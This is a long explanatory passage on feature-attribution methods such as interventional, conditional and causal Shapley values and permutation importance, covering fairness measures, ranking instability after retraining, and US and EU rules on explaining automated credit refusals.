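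*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, explains why one might still hesitate to use conditional mutual information. It considers an employer who may legitimately rely on some "critical" features, such as a coding test for software engineers, even if they produce a disparity. It aims to measure the disparity that these features do not account for. Two candidate measures are the conditional mutual information between gender and the decision, given the critical features, and the unique information about gender in the decision.

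The paper's example of the XOR rule is a job advertisement shown to men with high coding skills and women with low ones. If coding skill is the critical feature, conditional mutual information detects the discrimination and unique information misses it. If no feature is critical, both miss it because there is nothing to condition on.

Conditional mutual information can also be positive when there is no discrimination. Suppose a biased coding test gives Z + U, but the employer has another feature that reveals ability and hires on ability alone, so Ŷ = U. Gender has no effect on the decision. But among applicants with a test score of 1, half of the total, those of high ability are all women and those of low ability are all men, so the decision reveals their gender. The conditional mutual information between the decision and gender, given the test score, is therefore ½ bit. Unique information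 is correctly 0. In their 2020 paper, Dutta and colleagues describe it as a conservative estimate, since it can miss discrimination but is never positive when there is none.

They also prove that no measure based on records alone can have all six of the properties they want. One is that the measure is zero if an applicant's gender makes no difference to the decision when all other background causes are unchanged. Another is that it equals the total effect of gender if the employer has no critical features.

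Records of gender, test results and admissions decisions cannot be enough to show whether gender affects admission. Suppose half of the women and half of the men pass a test, and a college admits everyone who passes. In one version, the test measures ability. In the other, the examiners pass women of high ability and men of low ability. The records are identical in both versions, although gender is irrelevant in the first and decisive in the second. Access to the college's model would not help either, because the model admits whoever passed. The analyst would need to know how the test results came about.

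A later paper, *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023), applies the decomposition to federated learning, in which several clients, such as banks, train a shared model without pooling their data. The paper divides disparity into three parts. Unique disparity appears both within individual clients and in the combined population. Redundant disparity appears only in the combined population, for example if each bank treats men and women alike but the stricter bank has mostly female customers. Masked disparity appears only within clients, for example if one bank favours men and another favours women equally strongly. This last case is the XOR example with the bank in place of ability, and a regulator who looked only at the combined figures would miss the disparity.

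*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs* uses the decomposition to study conflicts between measures of group fairness. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) uses it to define when a pattern in a biased dataset is spurious.

### Retraining can reverse a ranking

Dutta and colleagues note a further problem in the example with two identical scores. Even if the committee keeps both scores, retraining the model may not reproduce the original weights. Since X1 and X2 are always equal, any two weights that add up to 1 give a real applicant the same result, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

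| Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Interventional contributions | Potential contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |

The potential contributions never change because the records never change, but the interventional ones can reverse completely. Measuring disparity in bits has an odd effect in the middle row, where the second score gets an equal share despite its weight of 1%. With X1 held constant, the output varies only slightly with X2, but its three possible values still give as much information about gender as before.

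In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) generalize this kind of reversal into a theorem about ranking features by importance. They want a ranking to be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking orders features by their importance scores in the trained model, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one puts one feature ahead of the other in every pair. They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if retraining can produce one model in which feature j scores higher than feature k and another in which k scores higher than j.

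The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say j, and a stable ranking must then put j first for both models. But k has the higher score in the second model, so a faithful ranking must put k first there. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

The theorem assumes that reversals happen, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. If two features play exactly symmetrical roles in the data and in training, each ordering is equally likely. For other features, experiments are needed to measure how often reversals happen.

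In their main test on real data, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP values. Two measurements of tumour cells, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2% of the time because one clearly matters more than the other.

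Of the 435 possible pairs, 162 had a flip rate above 10%, partly because each model had a different set of test cases. With the same test cases for all models, the number fell to 102.

The reversals also require randomness. When Caraker and colleagues switched off the random sampling of rows and columns during training, all 50 models gave identical rankings. When they trained each model on a different 80% of the data, the reversals returned. A college that retrains every year on new applicants could therefore see reversals even if its training procedure is deterministic.

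A survey of 77 public datasets, with 20 models for each, found that 71 had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one such pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. This happened in 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features and in 40 of the other 43. Part of that difference is expected, because a dataset with more features has more pairs that could change order.

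Caraker and colleagues regard 68% as a lower bound, since testing with 20 models would miss about two thirds of the pairs whose true rate is exactly 10%. But they also calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. Large datasets contain hundreds of pairs, so false positives could raise the figure.

Correlated features are not always unstable. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, and two other pairs of features had correlations of at least 0.5. None of the three pairs was unstable, because the features in each pair differed clearly in importance. Age, for example, contributed three times as much as length of credit history.

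The instability matters most when someone acts on the top-ranked feature. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants refused, the main reason given would have depended on which model the lender used.

They draw a similar conclusion about discrimination audits. If a proxy and an innocent feature are correlated and about equally important, an audit of one trained model is as likely to rank the proxy first as second. Two audits of separately trained models would then disagree half the time. A deployed model is fixed, however, so two auditors who compute its interventional values accurately will get the same ranking, but they cannot assume that the ranking will hold after the next retraining.

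Conditional Shapley values depend less on which of two similar features a model happens to use. If the features are identical, both get the same value, as they do with potential contributions. Such a tie gives up completeness in the theorem's sense. If the features are correlated but not identical, Caraker and colleagues prove that the order of their conditional values can still reverse when they have equal effects on the outcome and symmetrical positions in the causal graph.

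Their experiment on this point is weaker than their proof. It used the "interventional" mode of the SHAP software, which is closer to the interventional formula than to the conditional one. They caution that this mode does not exactly compute conditional or causal values, so the results are evidence about the software and not a definitive test of the theory.

The paper also gives conflicting results on how much two features' effects must differ before their order stops flipping. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one table and 0% in another.

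Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, averaging the importance scores and reporting a tie where the average does not separate two features. In simulated data, averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1%. For the features worst perimeter and worst area, the rate was still 30% with 25 models. It reached 0 with 50, but they had trained only 50 models in total, so every group of 50 probably contained the same ones. Their formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models to lower the rate to 5%.

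Averaging also changes what the explanation describes. The average reflects what the training procedure tends to produce, but the college judges each applicant with one model, which may ignore the second score.

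## A loan refusal and a search for cancer genes: the purpose decides

An applicant who is refused a loan wants an explanation of the model that refused it. A biologist who fits a model to patients' data would usually be happy to replace it with another that predicts equally well. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of Shapley values depends on this difference in purpose. Interventional values depend on how the model uses its inputs, so the paper calls them "true to the model". Conditional values also depend on how the features vary together, which makes them "true to the data". Kumar and colleagues had presented the existence of two rival versions as a serious problem for Shapley-value explanations, but Chen and colleagues think each version is right for some purposes.

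### The linear case

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model, f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. Under the interventional formula, an unknown feature adds its coefficient times its average, β_iμ_i, to the expected output. Once the feature is known, it adds β_ix_i instead. The change is the same whichever other features are already known, so averaging over the orders makes no difference, and the interventional Shapley value is

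φ_i = β_i(x_i − μ_i)

For the model f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 and a person whose three features all equal 1, both methods gave contributions of 1, 2 and 3 when the features were independent. Now suppose the features are normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8. Learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected value of x3 from 0 to 0.8, and learning that x3 = 1 does the same for x2. The table leaves out x1 because it is still independent of the others and contributes 1 regardless of the order in which the features are added.

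| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x2 only | 2 | 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4 |
| x3 only | 3 | 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6 |
| both | 5 | 5 |

The interventional values are still 2 and 3, but the conditional values are

x2: ½(4.4 − 0) + ½(5 − 4.6) = 2.4
x3: ½(4.6 − 0) + ½(5 − 4.4) = 2.6

As the correlation approaches 1, both conditional values approach 2.5. Chen and colleagues say that correlation splits the credit between the two features. That description fits this person, whose x2 and x3 agree, but not everyone. If x3 were −1 and x2 were still 1, the interventional values would be 2 and −3, and the conditional values would be 4 and −5. Someone with an unusual combination of features can therefore get conditional values much larger in magnitude than any coefficient in the model's formula.

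### Credit for body mass index

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on a linear model that predicted who would die within five years. They built it with data on 25,535 people from a US health survey and gave it four inputs: age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height.

The interventional value of BMI was zero for everyone, as the Dummy axiom requires, but its conditional value was not. Adding BMI to the list of features to explain also lowered the relative importance of the other four. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to detect indirect reliance on a sensitive feature a lender has left out, but they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find its proxies.

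The interventional values also need careful reading. In this model, a higher age raises the predicted risk of death, while higher blood pressure and a larger waist lower it. This describes the model correctly, but a patient would be wrong to take it as medical advice. The coefficient for blood pressure only describes how the prediction differs between people of the same age, income and waist size. The model was not designed to predict what happens when a person's blood pressure changes.

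### The loan test

Chen and colleagues ran their main test of the interventional method on loans from Lending Club. They trained a logistic regression model to predict whether a borrower would default, using features such as age, the number of open bank accounts and the amount requested. Logistic regression is a linear model of the log odds, which here is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of no default.

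They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, once with each method. Then, starting from the top of each ranking, they replaced up to ten features one at a time with the average for all applicants, recording the predicted log odds at each step. They reasoned that a useful explanation should show a refused applicant which changes lower the predicted risk fastest. Replacing features in the interventional order lowered it far more than replacing them in the conditional order.

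For a linear model, this result follows almost directly from the definition of the interventional value. Setting feature i to its average removes exactly β_i(x_i − μ_i) from the log odds, which is the feature's interventional value. Ranking features from the highest interventional value to the lowest therefore ranks them by how much each will lower the prediction in the test. No other ranking can do better at any step, whatever the data look like. Chen and colleagues point out this connection when they explain why the interventional ranking did best. The experiment adds the size of the gap, which shows that on real loan data the conditional method moves a lot of credit to features whose values barely affect the model.

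The test also makes some changes that no applicant could make, such as setting a person's age to the average. It changes each input alone, so a higher income never comes with higher savings or lower debts.

### The gene test

The other experiment concerns acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Biologists want to know which genes' activity determines whether a drug works against a patient's cancer. Nobody knows the full answer for a real drug, so Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to one. They took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients, chose 40 genes at random, and defined each patient's response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus random noise.

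They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. A random ranking would put about 4 of the 40 true genes in the top 100. The interventional and conditional rankings both did better than that, and the conditional ranking included more of the true genes.

The difference comes from how a Lasso treats correlated genes. Suppose two genes always have the same activity and need a combined weight of 1. The Lasso penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for weights of ½ and ½, so it doesn't favor splitting the weight between them. With real data, the Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it drops the true gene, that gene gets an interventional value of zero and falls to the bottom of the list. Its conditional value is still substantial,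 because its activity predicts the activity of the gene the model kept.

Replacing the Lasso with Elastic Net can solve the same problem. Elastic Net adds a second penalty, on the squares of the coefficients. The squares of 1 and 0 sum to 1, while those of ½ and ½ sum to ½, so the added penalty is smaller when correlated features share the weight. Interventional values found more true genes with Elastic Net than with the Lasso, and Chen and colleagues judge Elastic Net with interventional values about as effective as the Lasso with conditional values. It was also much faster, since tuning and fitting an Elastic Net took seconds, while part of the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A biologist who wants credit spread over correlated genes may therefore do better to change the model than to change the explanation method.

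Spreading the credit also raises the rank of genes that are merely correlated with a true cause. This drawback is tolerable if a laboratory will test the top candidates anyway, which is the case Chen and colleagues consider.

### Associations that mislead

In the gene simulation, the drug response depended on the genes and never affected them. In medicine, the outcome often affects the features, as when a disease changes a patient's test results. *cc-Shapley* shows how conditional values can then mislead a scientist. In its main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

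G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast has no effect on who has the disease.

Suppose the reading is 125. The formula then gives a chance of diabetes of about 96% if C is 20 but only about 3% if C is 60, because a large breakfast explains the high reading without any disease. The conditional Shapley values therefore associate more carbohydrate with less diabetes. A doctor interpreting the reading should take breakfast into account, but it would be absurd to conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

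Glucose is a collider here, meaning a variable that two others, breakfast and illness, both affect. Among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate less are more likely to be ill, even though breakfast and illness are unrelated in the whole population. The same thing happens in a second simulated example, where the patient has fasted and the features are glucose, average blood sugar and BMI. People with a high BMI are more likely to have diabetes in the simulated population, but the conditional Shapley values for BMI suggest the reverse.

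An explanation that is true to the data therefore reflects the associations in the data. Whether those associations indicate causes depends on how the data were generated, and the gene simulation was a favourable case.

### What an applicant can act on

An applicant who is refused a loan and asks what to change needs to know both how the model works and how an actual rise in income would affect savings and other features.

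Suppose a lender's score is income plus twice savings, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least −0.5. Both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An applicant who is one unit below average on both features scores −3. The interventional values are −1 for income and −2 for savings, so savings looks like the bigger obstacle.

Now suppose each extra unit of income leads people to save 0.8 more units. If the applicant's income rises to the average, the score goes up by 1 directly and by another 1.6 through savings. The new score is −0.4, and the applicant gets the loan. Raising only savings to the average adds 2, which brings the score to −1, and the lender still refuses.

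Causal Shapley values take such knock-on effects into account. Heskes and colleagues define them with

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where "do" means changing the features in the world. The features in S take the person's values, any features that they affect respond, and features that affect them stay as they were. In the example, v is −1 − 1.6 = −2.6 when only income is set. It is −2 when only savings are set, because savings do not affect income. The causal Shapley values are then

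income: ½(−2.6 − 0) + ½(−3 + 2) = −1.8
savings: ½(−2 − 0) + ½(−3 + 2.6) = −1.2

and income is now the bigger obstacle. Heskes and colleagues also show how to split each value into a direct and an indirect effect. For income, the direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect, through savings, is −0.8. Interventional values contain only direct effects, so they can miss a root cause that works entirely through other features.

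The result depends on why income and savings are correlated. If their correlation is 0.8, all four of the following accounts fit the same records.

| Why income and savings are correlated | Causal value of income | Causal value of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income affects savings | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Savings affect income | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Something else affects both | −1 | −2 |
| Each affects the other | −1.4 | −1.6 |

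The third row equals the interventional values because, in that case, changing one feature does not change the other. The conditional values are −1.4 and −1.6 whichever account is true. Heskes and colleagues object that conditional values attribute indirect effects to features even when something else affects both features and no indirect effect exists.

Even causal Shapley values don't measure what each of an applicant's possible actions would achieve. With the first account, raising income to the average would add 2.6 points, and raising savings alone would add 2. These effects total 4.6, but the Shapley values must add up to the 3 points that separate the applicant from the average. Income's Shapley value is below 2.6 because savings is set before income in half of the orders, and income then adds only its direct effect.

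Frye and colleagues proposed a variant, asymmetric Shapley values, that uses only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects. Income then gets the full −2.6, but savings get only −0.4, although raising them would add 2 points. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate another weakness with the XOR rule. If the two features are independent and the output is 1, each has a Shapley value of ¼. Declaring that one feature comes before the other changes the asymmetric values to 0 and ½, even if the first has no effect on the second. An applicant considering a particular step would learn more from a forecast of its effect than from any of these attributions.

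### The graph that causal values need

An analyst would ideally have a complete causal model to compute causal Shapley values for every possible set of features. Heskes and colleagues consider that unrealistic in practice, and add that some causal quantities cannot be determined from the data even with a complete graph. In their method, the analyst only has to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state for each group whether the remaining correlations inside it come from a common cause or from features that affect one another. The analyst can then estimate the rest from data.

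They tried this on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They put the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather, and assumed that the weather variables affect one another. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional values were almost the same for both predictions, with temperature contributing most. The causal values also included a contribution from the season, so they differed between a day that was cool for October and one that was mild for December.

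Few people would dispute that the season affects the weather. But a lender would have to decide the causal order of income, savings, debts, age and postcode, and reasonable people could disagree about several of those steps. Heskes and colleagues argue that causal values suit the way people think about causes, but they left testing this on users to later studies.

### Causal Shapley values in 2026

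Several papers from 2026 criticise or extend the method. *cc-Shapley* finds that, in the breakfast example, the causal values of Heskes and colleagues wrongly give carbohydrate a negative association with diabetes, as conditional values do. This happens because they explain the model's prediction, which falls when carbohydrate goes up and glucose stays the same. The paper's own measure explains the disease. It treats the feature of interest as observed and the other features as set by the analyst, and it gives carbohydrate a value of zero. That is the better answer for a scientist, but a loan applicant's position is different because a model's prediction can decide the application even when it is wrong about the world.

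*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) shows the same property of causal values in a small example. X affects M, which affects Y, and a model predicts M by averaging X and Y. When X and Y are both 1, the causal values are 0.375 for X and 0.125 for Y, while the conditional values are about 0.31 and 0.19. Using the causal graph reduces the credit for Y but does not remove it, because the model still uses Y to predict M even though Y is an effect of M and cannot influence it.

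Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to orders that set an effect before its cause. In the loan example, one of the two orders sets the applicant's savings to a low value while income is still unknown, which they consider incoherent if the savings are low partly because the income is low. They also reject asymmetric values, because a cause that always comes first never gets credit for working in combination with its effects. Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, treats each arrow in the causal graph as a separate player, so the arrows from income to savings and from income to the score can enter at different times. DAG-SHAP needs a complete graph, which is more than Heskes and colleagues require, and the graph can't have loops, which rules out features that affect each other.

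Researchers are also trying to reduce the amount of computation needed. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses the graph to identify redundant interventions that a program can skip. The paper treats do-Shapley values and causal Shapley values as the same thing, but *cc-Shapley* distinguishes them because do-Shapley values explain the actual outcome, while causal Shapley values explain a model.

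All of these methods depend on a graph. Algorithms can sometimes infer one from data, and *cc-Shapley* used such an algorithm successfully on 3,000 simulated linear systems. This worked because the noise in the simulations was not normally distributed, which helps the algorithm infer the direction of each effect. But according to the paper, finding a valid graph often takes expert knowledge.

### What US credit law asks for

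Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give specific, principal reasons for refusing credit, and a statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. US law does not require lenders to explain refusals in causal terms.

Under the official comment on the rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that refuses credit on the basis of a scoring system must give reasons that relate only to factors the system actually scored. The lender must give the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. Conditional Shapley values therefore cannot be the sole method of choosing reasons, because they can assign a contribution to a feature the model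 never used, as they did with BMI, and that feature could then appear on the notice.

The comments do not prescribe a method, but they describe two that are acceptable. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant's score was furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, the first method compares β_ix_i with β_iμ_i, and the difference is the interventional Shapley value. The second method uses the same formula with a different average.

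The choice of average can change the reasons given for a refusal. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for credit history. If all applicants average 45 points for income and 35 for credit history, the shortfalls are 25 and 20, and income is the main reason. If those who just pass average 30 and 32, the shortfalls are 10 and 17, and credit history is the main reason. Both notices would comply. In a complex model where features interact, individual factors don't have scores of their own. Interventional Shapley values are a natural extension of these methods to such models, but the comments do not address whether they are "substantially similar".

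The notice gives applicants much less information than a Shapley value would. The lender may write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short, and need not give any numbers. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must come from the factors the officer reviewed in the applicant's record. If an applicant passed the scoring stage and an officer then refused the loan, the reasons must still come from the officer's review, even if the model used the same factors.

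These requirements, including that the reasons be accurate, still applied in late 2026. The CFPB had withdrawn its guidance on AI but left the regulation and the official comments in place. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's earlier position was that a lender could not excuse a failure to comply by saying its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) also lists a 2023 circular that told lenders not to pick reasons from a sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate.

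In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, which took effect on 21 July. None of them concerns refusal notices, but the first removes the provisions that supported claims of disparate impact, for which distributional explanations are well suited. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued over the amendments on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

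According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes. An applicant could spot a wrong income figure, but a list of data does not show how much the income affected the decision.

### The European right to an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has come closer to asking for something an applicant can act on. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information she received indicated that her credit standing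 was very good, even though the assessment had led to the refusal.

The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and its main purpose is to let that person contest them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies the right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

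The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is a suggestion about how to comply, not a fixed requirement. But it describes an interventional explanation, which the company can easily produce. The applicant cannot, because they have neither the model nor the records.

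The Court's wording leaves unclear which kind of variation it means. If the applicant with low income and savings entered an average income on the form, the score would rise only to −2, and the lender would still refuse. If the applicant actually earned an average income, the score would eventually rise to −0.4, which is enough to get the loan. A variation in the data most naturally means the change on the form, which the company can report without a causal graph. An applicant who relied on that answer alone would conclude that a better-paid job wouldn't help.

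If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026) reports that since 20 November 2026, people in France who are refused credit after an automated analysis have also been able to ask for an explanation and a human review.

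## When the test inputs describe people who cannot exist

A company that changes one entry on a form and reruns its model may create a record that no real person could have. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give the example of patients whose systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, is below their diastolic pressure. Mixing values from different records can produce people who finished high school before they were born. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note that testing pregnancy status in a model that also uses gender means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

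The model still returns a number for a record of a person who cannot exist. But the training data contained nothing similar, so the number depends on how the model happens to extrapolate beyond that data. This is the main technical objection to interventional explanations.

Impossible inputs can make up a large share of the test. Suppose systolic pressure averages 120 with a standard deviation of 15, diastolic pressure averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and both are normally distributed. To measure what a systolic reading of 90 contributes, an analyst keeps the 90 and draws diastolic readings from the whole population. About 16% of the resulting inputs have a diastolic pressure above the systolic pressure, which is impossible.

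*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that whenever groups of features depend on each other, the test inputs of interventional SHAP have a different distribution from the real data. This causes problems when the test inputs combine features in ways that are very rare or absent in the real data. The difference can be harmless if, for example, two features agree 90% of the time, because mixing records only makes the rarer combinations more common, and the training data contains examples of all of them.

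### A combination that never occurs

Mase and colleagues use a small example with three features, each 0 or 1. The combination (1,1,0) is impossible, and the other seven are equally common. For instance, an office might pay a grant to every student who is a parent and to some other people. If x1 marks parents, x2 students and x3 grant recipients, (1,1,0) describes a student parent without the grant, and no such person exists.

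The model f = x1·x2·(1 − x3) outputs 1 for (1,1,0), which describes a person who cannot exist, and 0 for everyone who can. We want to explain its output for the person (0,0,0).

The conditional formula uses only real people, whose outputs are all 0, so v(S) is 0 for every set of features S, which makes all three conditional Shapley values 0.

For the interventional formula, the analyst fills in the unknown values from one of the seven real cases, picked at random. When only x3 is known, the analyst keeps x3 = 0 and copies x1 and x2 from that case. Only one of the seven cases, (1,1,1), supplies two 1s. The input is then (1,1,0) and the output is 1, so v is 1/7.

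For every other set, v is 0. If x1 or x2 is known, its value is 0, so the product is 0. If nothing is known, the analyst copies all three values from the same real case, whose output is 0.

With the same weights as for three employees, the interventional Shapley values are

x1: ⅓(0 − 0) + ⅙(0 − 0) + ⅙(0 − 1/7) + ⅓(0 − 0) = −1/42
x2: ⅓(0 − 0) + ⅙(0 − 0) + ⅙(0 − 1/7) + ⅓(0 − 0) = −1/42
x3: ⅓(1/7 − 0) + ⅙(0 − 0) + ⅙(0 − 0) + ⅓(0 − 0) = +1/21

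The contributions add up to 0 because this person's output equals the average. But a reader could conclude from them that not being a parent and not being a student each lowered the person's score, and that not getting the grant raised it. Every real person has the same score, and the nonzero contributions come entirely from a record that describes no real person.

A model that always returned 0 would give the same output as this one for all seven real cases, but its interventional values would all be 0. The two models differ only on inputs that describe no real person, so data on real people cannot show which set of interventional values is right.

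### How large the errors can be

Hooker and Mentch studied permutation importance, a common interventional measure. To compute it, an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases, reruns the model and records how much the prediction error rises.

In their simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of these, x1 and x2, were correlated. When the correlation was 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above the other three features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order. All three kinds of model ranked the features correctly when the features were independent.

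A simpler simulation shows why random forests go wrong. The outcome is x1 plus noise, and x2 is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. A random forest averages many decision trees, which divide the data into boxes and predict the average outcome in each box. Almost no cases have high x1 and low x2, so a box that covers that corner has to extend far enough to include real cases. Some of these boxes include cases where both features are high, and others include cases where both are low. The forest averages their predictions, so its prediction in the corner depends on x2 even though the outcome does not. Neural networks have a different problem. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data and found that their predictions varied much more away from the data than near it.

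In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) found much larger errors on a well-known dataset of 506 records on house values around Boston. One of their models was a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features. It predicted well, explaining about 92% of the variation in the test data.

Shuffling the feature for land zoned for large lots raised this model's mean squared error by about 220, whereas predicting the average value for every house would give an error of only about 84. Shuffling the feature in a way that preserved its relationship with the others raised the error by only 0.72. For the crime rate, switching to this second method reduced the increase from about 95 to 0.65.

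Products of features probably explain much of this. Mase and colleagues plot the same data and show that areas with many large lots have little crime. Shuffling creates areas with many large lots and a lot of crime, so a product that was always small in the training data becomes very large.

The Shapley values were just as implausible. For one house, the property tax rate had a SHAP value of $448,000, although the house's actual value was $8,800 and its predicted value was $6,000. One of the predictions used in the calculation was −$1 million.

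Not all of the drop from 220 to 0.72 comes from correcting an error, however. Restricted shuffling measures only what a feature adds to the others, so correlated features get less credit even if the model is perfect. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that, in the ten-feature simulation, the correct restricted importance of x1 and x2 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 each as the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.9, although their weights stay the same.

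The size of the problem also depends on the model. In a neural network trained on the housing data, access to highways was about four times as important with ordinary shuffling as with restricted shuffling. The random forest's results changed much less. A forest predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so it cannot predict a value outside their range, such as minus a million dollars. A linear model without products of features is even safer, because changing a feature by a given amount has the same effect on the prediction for every input. Analysts can check for the problem by plotting the model's predictions for the test inputs, as Borgonovo and colleagues did, and looking for values far outside the normal range.

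### Why impossible inputs can still matter

Defenders of interventional explanations can reply that the output for (1,1,0) is still a fact about the function. This fits Janzing and colleagues' view that an intervention changes the values entered into the computer, not the person.

The model's output for such inputs matters in practice if they may arrive later. If the office stops paying the grant automatically, some student parents will no longer have it, and the model will give each of them a 1. A clerk could also create the combination today by forgetting to record a grant. The interventional values of −1/42 and +1/21 give an indirect sign of this behaviour, while conditional values computed from today's records cannot. Running the model on (1,1,0) would show it more clearly than either.

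It is also hard to say which inputs are impossible. A systolic blood pressure below the diastolic one is clearly impossible. But Mase and colleagues also mention a defendant with the youngest age and the highest number of previous arrests in the data, which is extremely unlikely but not impossible. They consider it exceedingly difficult to distinguish impossible inputs from unlikely ones using a sample, and they accept that combinations nobody has yet observed could have good uses.

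They also regard a low permutation importance score as more informative than a high one. If shuffling a feature hardly raises the error, the feature probably contributes little to the predictions. If the error rises a lot, the feature may be important, or the model may extrapolate badly.

Whether extrapolation is a flaw depends on the question. Gnasso considers it a drawback when the question is which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. Someone who wants to know how the program responds to any entry has less reason to object. But an auditor should also test realistic cases, because a program that behaves well on impossible inputs may still behave badly on real ones.

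### Methods that stay near real data

Several methods try to keep the test inputs realistic. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) estimate the conditional distribution, whereas the original SHAP software assumed that features were independent. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. But they judge correctness against the conditional value, and Janzing and colleagues consider the change a mistake because they reject that standard.

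One of their estimators assumes that the features are jointly normal. In the blood pressure example, suppose the two readings have a correlation of 0.7. A systolic reading of 90 is two standard deviations below average, so the expected diastolic reading is 80 − 0.7 × 2 × 10 = 66, with a standard deviation of about 7. About 0.04% of diastolic draws are above 90, compared with 16% before. Impossible patients are rare but still occur, because a normal distribution has no hard limits. The estimator will also be wrong if the features are far from normal, as yes-or-no features are.

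Another of their estimators makes no such assumption. It gives each recorded case a weight of

w = exp(−D² / 2σ²)

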